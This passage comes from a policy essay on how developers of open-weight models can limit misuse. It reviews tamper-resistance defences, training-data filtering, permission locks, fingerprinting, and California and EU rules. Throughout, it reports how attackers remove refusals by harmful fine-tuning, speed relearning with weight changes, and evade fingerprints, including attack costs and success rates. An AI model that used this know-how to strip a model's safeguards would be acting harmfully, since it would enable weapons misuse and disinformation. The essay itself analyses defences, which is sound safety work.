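Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* why high curvature doesn't always make an attack slow. If the attacker's error falls steeply from the starting point, even a short step can reduce it a lot. A developer should therefore also make the error nearly flat in the direction of harmful behaviour. Their method, BECON, makes the curvature much greater in some directions than in others and trains the model so that a small harmful update barely reduces the attacker's error.

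Most of the protection seems to come from flattening the ground. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems after replacing a fifth of them with harmful examples. The ordinary model then gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious requests. Changing the curvature alone lowered this to 20.1%, flattening the ground alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

A person with the weights doesn't have to include any harmless examples in the training data. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after training on harmful data only, by the number of passes through the data.

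| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON protected very well against a short attack, but after 50 passes about half of the model's answers were harmful. RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes. By 100 passes, the three defences were within about three percentage points of one another. Raising the learning rate had much the same effect as adding passes. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

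BECON also had mixed effects on performance. With the defence, the model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on school science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of common sense, but it was better at avoiding popular misconceptions. It could still learn harmless tasks, although it learned maths less well, reaching 16.0% instead of 18.2%. These losses are much smaller than TAR's in TamperBench, but they are still a reason for a developer to hesitate to use BECON, particularly if its competitors don't use it.

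### Accidents and determined attackers

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. B's tampering is malicious. The same delay can be very useful against accidental tampering but almost useless against an attack.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes A's model on its medical notes and stops when the model summarises them well enough. The hospital has no reason to look for settings that defeat the refusals. A safeguard that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps may therefore survive, even though B could have removed it by fine-tuning for another hour.

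Some of the best results are for fine-tuning that isn't meant to cause harm. In the TamperBench tests, a defence called CRL was no better than ordinary refusal training against deliberate attacks, but it lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. When 5% of the examples in otherwise ordinary data were harmful, BECON reduced the share of harmful answers from 10.7% to 2.0%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages could easily include a few such examples without knowing it.

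SpecDef is less useful here than it first appears. It would make it harder to remove safeguards by accident, as Rosati and colleagues suggest it might, but only because the hospital couldn't fine-tune the model at all.

A delay is useful against B only if it lasts longer than B is willing to keep trying. It doesn't give A time to intervene, because A doesn't know that the attack has started. Some people, such as bored teenagers, will give up if the usual method fails, and stopping them is worthwhile. But the delay does nothing to stop C once B has shared the altered model.

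These defences also don't cover every way to misuse a model. TAR and RepNoise are designed to stop fine-tuning, not cleverly worded requests that get past a model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues point out that SpecDef doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a different model to imitate the first one's answers.

Even a modest defence against harmful fine-tuning might help a developer in court. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer may be liable for failing to take reasonable care if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause serious harm. A developer that had tested a defence and published the results would have a better answer to that claim. Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying harmful fine-tuning before releasing it.

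A defence against accidents could also make a licence fairer and easier to enforce. If a model's refusals reliably survived ordinary fine-tuning, an honest user would be much less likely to break a term like NVIDIA's old guardrail clause by accident, and a version with no refusals would be better evidence that B had removed them on purpose.

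## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

Defences added to a finished model are meant to suppress something it has already learned, and a few hundred steps of further training usually bring it back. A developer could instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker might then have to teach the model a whole subject rather than just remove its refusals.

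### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons.

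The filter had two stages. For the first, the researchers used an existing language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive biology. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The list includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so a flagged document could easily be about public health. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

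In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples estimated whether each flagged document really belonged to the forbidden subject, so that harmless ones could be kept. Even when the researchers used both stages throughout, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific text. The strict version of the filter skipped the second stage and deleted everything the list flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase and 9% in the final phase. A milder version used the second stage only in the final phase, where it deleted 5% of the documents.

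O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. They found that many of the questions could be answered correctly without reading them. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Three other language models got at least half the questions right when they saw only the possible answers. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

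| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as someone guessing. Their general abilities hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average score comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models better.

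These models had limited knowledge even without filtering. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half of the full biology test right. On the 868-question version, the unfiltered model scored 43% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 65%. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether a larger model, which learns more from each document, needs a stricter filter.

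### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training.

Filtering also held up well under harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models' biology scores didn't rise when the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its medical notes would therefore be unlikely to restore much knowledge of biological weapons by mistake.

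Ten thousand steps of training is still cheap for a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for real weapons information. This hope is reasonable, but once someone has compiled such a collection, they can share it, just as B shares an altered model.

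The figure of 10,000 steps also depends on how the attacker trains the model. O'Brien and colleagues report one learning rate for the attack, but in the comparison with TAR and RepNoise, a model trained on filtered data lasted only about 126 steps at the highest learning rate.

### Viruses and medicine

Maiwald's group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to design new proteins, but somebody might use them to design a more dangerous virus. Some developers already filter the training data for biological models. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

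The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but barely changed their performance on other proteins. As the models got larger, those trained on the full data improved a lot at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while those trained on the filtered data improved only about a third as much.

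But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even in the largest model. An attacker can easily find the data here, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, which makes the trend less certain.

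In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by adding a second defence during training. They removed medical documents from the training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

In the largest model, with about a billion weights, filtering alone delayed an attacker very little. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel) of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With the extra steps, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as many, so the method may work better at larger sizes. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the larger model's original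 training data.

Filtering resisted 305 million tokens in one study and 100,000 in another, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers, which a model can probably improve at by picking up their style and vocabulary. The other study used WMDP questions, which test knowledge of particular facts. A developer that wants to know how long its own filter would last has to test it on the subject the developer cares about.

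### Information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

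How much this matters is hard to say. Someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. But a model connected to a search engine could find the paper for them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model trained without the dangerous material might also be worse at finding it. They knew of no study that had tested this in large models.

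The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology instead of the real thing. They had another AI model rewrite the sensitive papers with plausible errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This made relearning slightly slower on one test but often raised the models' scores on others. The researchers suspect the fake papers familiarised the models with biological language and helped them guess.

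### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work much less well when the harm lies in how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers.

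Their explanation is that rare technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can find and remove them. A willingness to insult people or obey a criminal doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model learn to avoid it. The hypothesis fits the other evidence fairly well, but it is still a hypothesis, and the models tested had only 1.7 billion weights. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss didn't work.

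Offensive computer hacking might be a good subject for filtering because it takes knowledge, but people who defend computers need nearly all of that knowledge too.

### Does removing information guarantee slow relearning?

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the reasoning behind filtering and retested the Deep Ignorance models. Their argument connects two quantities. Recovery time is the number of training steps an attacker needs to bring the model's error on a harmful task below a chosen level. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

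*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know *X*. For example, a good weather forecast has high mutual information with tomorrow's weather, while two separate coin tosses have no mutual information.

A perfect filter can reduce the mutual information between the weights and the removed documents to zero, but this doesn't guarantee a long recovery time. In the counterexample by Rosati and colleagues, the model relearns a task in one step. It multiplies its input, *X*, by a single weight, *a*. The input is either 1 or −1, with equal chances, and the right answer is the same number. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, its output is always 0, which gives no information about the right answer.

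The attacker's error is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore raises *a* from 0 to 1, and the model now gets every answer right.

In a small variation of this example, the model may never learn the task. Suppose it has two weights and its output is *a* × *b* × *X*. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, it again learns the task in one step. If both are 0, ordinary training never teaches it anything, because a slight change to either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Both versions start with no information about the right answer, so a developer can't tell them apart by measuring how much information they contain.

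The one-weight model learns so fast because its input already contains the answer, which it only has to pass on. Real models have a weaker form of this advantage, because filtered training data still teaches them English, chemistry and a good deal of ordinary biology. But the one-weight example only rules out a guarantee based on mutual information alone. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly a real filtered model learns the missing material.

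### The retest of the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both the unfiltered model and the strictly filtered one on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They also attacked a version of the filtered model whose weights they had first changed without affecting its outputs. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on 100 other questions |
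|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change completely closed the gap on the questions used for training. The same kind of change made the unfiltered model slower to attack than the filtered one. The unfiltered model then typically took 225 steps to reach 60% on the training questions, compared with 125 before the change and 150 for the filtered model as released. Because the unfiltered model had learned from all the biology papers, its resistance can't have come from missing information.

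Rosati and colleagues go further than their results when they suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once one allows for changes like these. The models had just trained on the first set of questions, so high scores there may partly reflect memory. On the other 100 questions, a gap of 6 percentage points remained, down from about 15. With so few questions and only three runs, which differed by several points, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

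The attack also differed greatly from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used one learning rate and a single pass through fewer than 1,200 multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used 305 million tokens of scientific text. The questions also included the 405 that other models had answered without reading them, so part of the filtered model's gain may have come from better guessing rather than knowledge of biology.

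Still, the retest makes it hard to treat 10,000 steps as a minimum. The change needed no extra data and almost no other resources, and an attacker could make it too. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering greatly slowed the attacks they tried, but said their tests could not establish the worst case. Rosati and colleagues are also more cautious in their discussion, where they say that their result limits what a developer can certify, not whether filtering is useful.

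O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. O'Brien also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, but it came out before the challenge and so doesn't address it. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the long attack on scientific text after making the change, and to measure the result with questions that models can't answer by guessing.

### A choice made before training

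A developer has to choose its filter before training. If it later discovers that the filter missed something important, it may have to retrain the model from scratch. The contract for the computers that trained the Deep Ignorance models cost $476,000, even though those models were small. A company that builds on someone else's weights can't use this method, because the original developer has already chosen the data.

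Filtering the training data changes the weights, and any change to the weights affects everyone who receives them. B and C would therefore both start with a model that contained little information about biological weapons.

But most licence restrictions cover how a model is used, and filtering can only remove knowledge of a subject. A developer that wanted to enforce OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice could leave out medical texts, but that would withhold the knowledge from doctors as well as from people selling fake cures. The developer couldn't remove the model's ability to write disinformation without also removing its ability to write news. Even if A had filtered out every dangerous fact about biology, B could still train away the model's refusals, and C could use the result to fill a network of fake news sites.

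## Can a developer keep a key to the model or leave a mark in it?

Tamper resistance and data filtering limit what B can turn a model into. A developer could instead require people to get its permission each time they run the model, or mark the model so that the developer can recognise copies later. A mark wouldn't stop B from removing the refusals, but it might show that B's upload came from A.

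### A model that needs permission to run

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposed a kind of model file that anyone could download and run on their own computer (open), that the developer could charge for each use of (monetizable), and that would give good answers only for uses the developer has authorised (loyal). The idea began as a white paper for Sentient, a startup that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology, so it has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one.

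Suppose B wants to ask A's model a question, *x*. B's computer turns *x* into a short code and sends the code to A. If A approves, it uses a secret key to produce a permission, *p*, that works only for that question. B then runs the locked model on *x* and *p*.

Call the original model *M* and the locked version *L*, and let *d* measure how much two answers differ. The locked model has to satisfy two conditions:

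*d*(*L*(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ *u* if the permission is valid

*d*(*L*(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > *r* if it is not

Here *u* is a small loss of quality that honest users will accept, and *r* is a larger one that makes unauthorised answers much less useful. The lock also mustn't slow the model down much. B must not be able to build a copy that works without permission, or forge permission for a new question, even with the whole file and a collection of answers that A authorised earlier.

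The permission check has to be mixed into the model's own calculations so thoroughly that removing it ruins the model. If a program only checked the permission and then ran the model, B could read the program, delete the check and keep the model.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock is perfect against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because that person can learn to imitate the model. By their estimate, the number of answers needed grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error the imitator will tolerate, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The developer therefore has to cap the number of answers it authorises. (Companies that host their models face the same problem.) They also prove that a secure lock is possible if developers can apply indistinguishability obfuscation to the model, which means scrambling programs so that nobody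 can tell apart the scrambled versions of two that do the same thing. They treat this as an ideal and look for practical substitutes.

One substitute is ordinary obfuscation, which makes the program hard to follow. It adds almost no running time, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to undo it eventually. Another is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. B would run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only A could decrypt. Its security rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, but it multiplies the running time by between 1,000 and 100,000, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

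None of these locked files is an open-weight model in the usual sense. Cheng (2025) explains in *OML*, a set of slides on the proposal, that "open" here means open access rather than open weights. If B can read all the weights and see how the model uses them, B can do the same calculation without the check. People can inspect, merge and fine-tune Llama or Qwen because nothing is hidden, so a developer that wants a lock has to take away much of that freedom.

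Privacy also conflicts with safety. The code that B sends to A can hide the question, which helps a hospital keep its patients' details private. A can still count B's requests and cut B off, but it can't see whether B is asking for disinformation. If A insists on reading the questions, B loses one of the main reasons for running the model on its own computers.

### Encrypted weights on a customer's computer

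A lock is more practical when A supplies its model to one known customer, such as a bank, because A can specify the hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory stays encrypted, with keys that even the machine's administrator can't read. A sends the bank encrypted weights and a program for running them. When the bank starts the program, the chip produces a signed report identifying the software in the protected area. A releases the decryption key only if the report shows that the software is unaltered. The bank can then use the model but can't copy the decrypted weights.

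A can build limits into this program, such as a maximum number of requests. The program could also include a filter for harmful requests, which the bank, unlike the user of an open-weight model, couldn't turn off. If the bank needs to fine-tune the model, the program could do it inside the protected area and record each new version, which would make the auditor's job much easier.

Cheng and colleagues thought this method impractical for large models because commercial graphics processors didn't yet support it. Processors now do, and the slowdown is modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured models ran about 1–3% slower, although standard software could slow them by 30–40%. Training on eight processors was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work at the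 company Confidential.ai, but Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) got broadly similar results in an academic test on an older NVIDIA chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a slowdown of 4–8%, which shrank as the chip handled more requests at once.

The method can also work on small devices. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes TZ-LLM, a system that decrypts a model one layer at a time inside the secure area of an Arm chip, the type used in most phones.

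All of this works only if the chip maker built the protected area properly. Researchers have found flaws in such hardware, and Asad and Grunseid measured only its speed, not its security. The bank also keeps the machine in its own building and can spend as long as it likes trying to break in. Once the bank has extracted the weights, A gains nothing by withholding the key. Protected hardware is a good defence against a careless employee or a customer tempted to cut corners, but I don't expect it to hold indefinitely against a hostile government.

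### The risk to the customer

A hospital that needs A's permission to run a model depends on A even though the file is on the hospital's own computers. The model could stop working if A's server failed, or if A went bankrupt or wanted more money. Cheng and colleagues complain that companies offering hosted models can filter or change them without users' consent, but a permission system gives some of that power back to the developer.

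It also creates security risks. Someone who broke into A's permission server might be able to shut down the model for every customer at once, and a customer that can't read the weights can't examine them for hidden behaviour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that an army would worry about this more than most customers.

Cheng proposes having a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain, issue the permissions under rules that everyone can check. This would stop A from refusing customers arbitrarily, but also from refusing a dangerous customer whom the rules hadn't anticipated. A simpler solution is a key that works for a year without contact with A. The hospital would be safer, but A would have to wait up to a year to cut off a customer that broke its contract.

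### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint is a set of secret questions to which a model gives recognisable answers. To make one, the developer writes questions that other people are unlikely to ask and pairs each with an answer that a model would rarely give. The method in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely ones, and picks at random from those just below. For example, if a question asks which herb goes best with tomatoes, most models will say basil, so the developer might choose dill.

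A then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary text so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. According to Cheng's slides, researchers added 24,576 pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful. A publishes the model but keeps the questions secret. If A later comes across a suspicious chatbot, A asks it the questions and counts how many answers match.

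One matching answer is weak evidence that a model is A's. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving A's secret answer to any one question, and A asks ten. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one match is almost 10%. The chance of at least three is about 1 in 8,800, and the chance of at least four is about 1 in 500,000. A can therefore set a threshold of four and still recognise its model after fine-tuning has erased six of the ten secret answers.

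The answers may not be independent, since models trained on the same web pages can share the same odd habits. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that testing many models also increases the risk of a false accusation. With a threshold of three matches, a search through 10,000 unrelated models would wrongly identify about one. The more models A tests, the stricter its threshold should be.

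A developer that didn't add a fingerprint before release can look for quirks the model already has. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives wrong answers that an unrelated model usually doesn't. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers was probably derived from the original. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, construct prompts that make the original slightly more likely to produce one word than another, then check whether the suspect favors the same words. They first measure how often unrelated models agree, to allow for coincidence.

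If B has published the altered weights, A can compare the files directly and doesn't need to ask the model anything.

### Do fingerprints survive fine-tuning and merging?

The table shows how well three methods recognised related models from quirks the models already had. The first two use only a model's answers, while *AttnDiff* uses its internal attention patterns.

| Test | Related models tested | Share recognised | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
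|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | About 700 fine-tuned or quantized variants of five models | 81–98%, depending on the model and the change | At most 1.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 98 pairs, including merged models and models trained to imitate another | 87.8% | 1% |
| *AttnDiff* (2026) | 36 variants of Llama 2 | 100% | 8 of 33 |

In *AttnDiff*, a stricter threshold produced no false matches, but the method no longer caught every related model.

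These rates don't transfer well from one test to another. When Zhang and colleagues tried Hu's method on their own pairs, it recognised only 7% of the related models at a 1% false-positive rate, and three other rivals did little better. Much of the difference came from the format of the prompts, because the fingerprints often came from models given plain text, while many of the suspect models used a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best rival recognised 82%, compared with 90% for Stemma.

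Added fingerprints vary even more in how well they survive changes to the model. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) spread an owner's signature across 192 questions with two possible answers each. They used an error-correcting code so that the owner can recover the whole signature even if up to eight of its 24 parts are wrong. The signature survived every kind of fine-tuning and merging they tried on three models, and it never appeared in the unmarked originals. Five older schemes did much worse. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, merging reduced the success rate of all five to about 4% or less.

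One of those older schemes, Instructional Fingerprinting, worked 0% of the time on two of the three models after fine-tuning. But in *DNF* (2026) it still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning, while a different scheme dropped to 0%. A developer would have to test a fingerprint on its own model before relying on it.

Most of these tests involved ordinary changes to a model, not attempts to hide its origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a determined host could evade ten recent schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. Several of these researchers also worked on OML, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Hong's scheme and Stemma are newer and weren't among the ten, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against an attacker who adapts to it.

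### What does a match prove?

A match between two models can show where one came from, but not who copied or changed it. In 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It turned out to be an internal model that Mistral had shared privately. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights and confirmed that Miqu descended from Meta's Llama 2, but the comparison could not identify who leaked Miqu.

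A could narrow this down by giving each private customer a copy with a different fingerprint. If the bank's copy appeared online, A would know whose copy had leaked, but not whether an employee or a burglar was responsible. Cheng and colleagues warn that customers could weaken the fingerprints by merging their copies. In a public release, B and C normally get the same file as everyone else, so A can't use a fingerprint to tell them apart.

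A match also doesn't show what someone used the model for. To test for a match, A has to ask the model the secret questions, which A can't do if C runs it on a private computer. A can't use the model's published writing instead, because a fake news article on C's website, for example, doesn't contain the answer to a secret question.

Fingerprints work better against a business that offers the model to the public. In the first practical version of OML, such a business signs a licence, puts down a deposit and reports every use. Testers then anonymously ask the model secret questions. If it gives a fingerprint answer to a request that the business never reported, the business loses its deposit. Thirty questions would have a 96% chance of catching a business that hid a tenth of its use (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). But Cheng acknowledges that private use goes undetected, and that the developer can't take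 the model back from a business that cheats.

In a dispute, B might claim that A invented the secret questions after seeing how B's model answered them. Hong and colleagues recommend that A deposit a coded record of the fingerprint with a timestamping service before releasing the model. A can later reveal the questions and show that they match the record. But anyone who learns the questions can block them, so A needs to keep some secret for later disputes.

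Zhang and colleagues describe a Stemma score as statistical evidence, not definitive proof, and say it should not be the only basis for enforcement. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a search through 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 100 false matches. The method is more useful for checking a model that A already has reason to suspect, together with that model's documentation and development records.

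A perfect match wouldn't give A a legal right it didn't already have, or show that B accepted A's licence. But it may embarrass B into acting. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after public scrutiny, including fingerprint tests, showed that they had built it on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without giving credit.

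## What can governments add to a developer's control, or take from it?

A's licence works only if A has something to license and people agree to the terms. Legislatures don't need either condition, because they can order B, C or a website to do something even if that party has never dealt with A. Governments can also weaken a developer's control by favouring models with fewer restrictions, or by refusing a supplier's terms when they are the customer.

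### California's rule on revoking licences

The California AI Transparency Act is mainly about labelling pictures, video and sound made with AI. A developer must have its system put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in each file to identify the developer, the system and the date. Someone who runs an image generator on their own computer could switch the marking off, so the legislature also regulated licences.

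The original clause in the *California AI Transparency Act* required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark. A developer that knew a licensee had removed this ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

These rules applied for less than two months. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) had delayed the whole act until 2 August 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) still listed the 96-hour deadline on 3 August. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The table compares the rules before and after SB 1000, using the bill text published by CalMatters (2026).

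| | Original act | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with more than a million monthly visitors or users | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use |
| When the developer grants a licence | It must require the licensee by contract to keep the marking | It must tell the licensee about the act's requirements |
| When the developer learns of a breach | It must revoke the licence within 96 hours | It has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, if it can identify the licensee |
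| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | Public lawyers can ask for a court order | The developer must report the licensee to the Attorney General |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, says the changes would make the act compatible with common licensing practices. The original rule conflicted with some of those practices. Apache 2.0, for instance, grants an irrevocable copyright licence, which the act could have required a developer to revoke. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the draft left developers with the burden of policing their models' users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes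 the final version as replacing revocation with notice, remediation and reporting.

### Can revocation work on downloaded weights?

Revoking a licence doesn't delete the file, and it may have no legal effect if nobody owns the weights. The strongest part of the original rule was therefore the state's order to stop, which applied whether or not the developer had a copyright.

SB 1000 extends that order to copies and modified versions. Read literally, though, the order now applies only to a licensee that has received a notice. If the developer ends the licence instead of sending a notice, the licensee may have no clear duty under this clause to stop. The licensee may still have duties of its own, since someone who publishes an altered image generator could count as the producer of a new system.

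Suppose A's model makes pictures and B uploads a version that no longer marks them. If A knows who B is, A has to act within 72 hours. If A knows only a username, it may have no duty to act, and under SB 1000 developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. C's pictures carry no mark, so they don't show which model C used. Even a marked picture can lose its watermark through a screenshot or file compression, according to the committee's analysis. The act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to C's fake articles.

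A rule about hosting sites may be more useful. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. A could report B's upload to the site, which would then find it hard to deny knowing about it. A wouldn't need a copyright or a contract with B. But the rule could cause trouble for honest developers of image models, because they often add the disclosures with separate software and the weights alone may not produce them.

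Only public lawyers, such as the Attorney General or a city attorney, can sue under the act. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation for a developer. These penalties could add up quickly for a company, but they would have little effect on someone the state can't find.

### Europe's relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act gives some developers a reason to drop their use restrictions. The duties it imposes on suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, are lighter if the models are open source. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, developers of open-source models don't have to provide some of the technical documentation or some of the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content.

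To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model, according to guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail because of its rule for large hosting businesses, as would Llama 4's because it doesn't grant companies based in the EU rights to its multimodal models.

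The guidelines appear to allow some safety terms, if they are proportionate and address serious risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model to develop weapons should be acceptable. OpenRAIL-M is a harder case because its list of use restrictions is long and some of them, such as the ban on medical advice, are broad.

This is probably a weak incentive for a large company, which can afford the extra paperwork. The relief also isn't available for models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. The developers of the most powerful models therefore lose nothing under this rule by restricting their models' use. The incentive matters more to a university or small company that wants to add a few restrictions but can't afford a compliance department.

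The Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't apply to open-weight models, so the US, like the EU, treats open models more lightly.

### When does someone who changes a model become its provider?

A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider under the AI Act, with duties that cover the modification. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, that threshold would be about 700,000 hours on a single chip of the kind OpenAI used. B can remove a model's refusals in minutes, which would fall far below the threshold.

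Cursor's coding model is a better candidate. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total computing power. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as K2.5's, or nine times the threshold.

The test measures how much work someone put into a change, not how dangerous the change is. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes therefore doesn't have to document a model it didn't build. But these rules also place no obligations on B, whose small change may do far more harm than Cursor's large one.

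### San Francisco's suit against "nudification" websites

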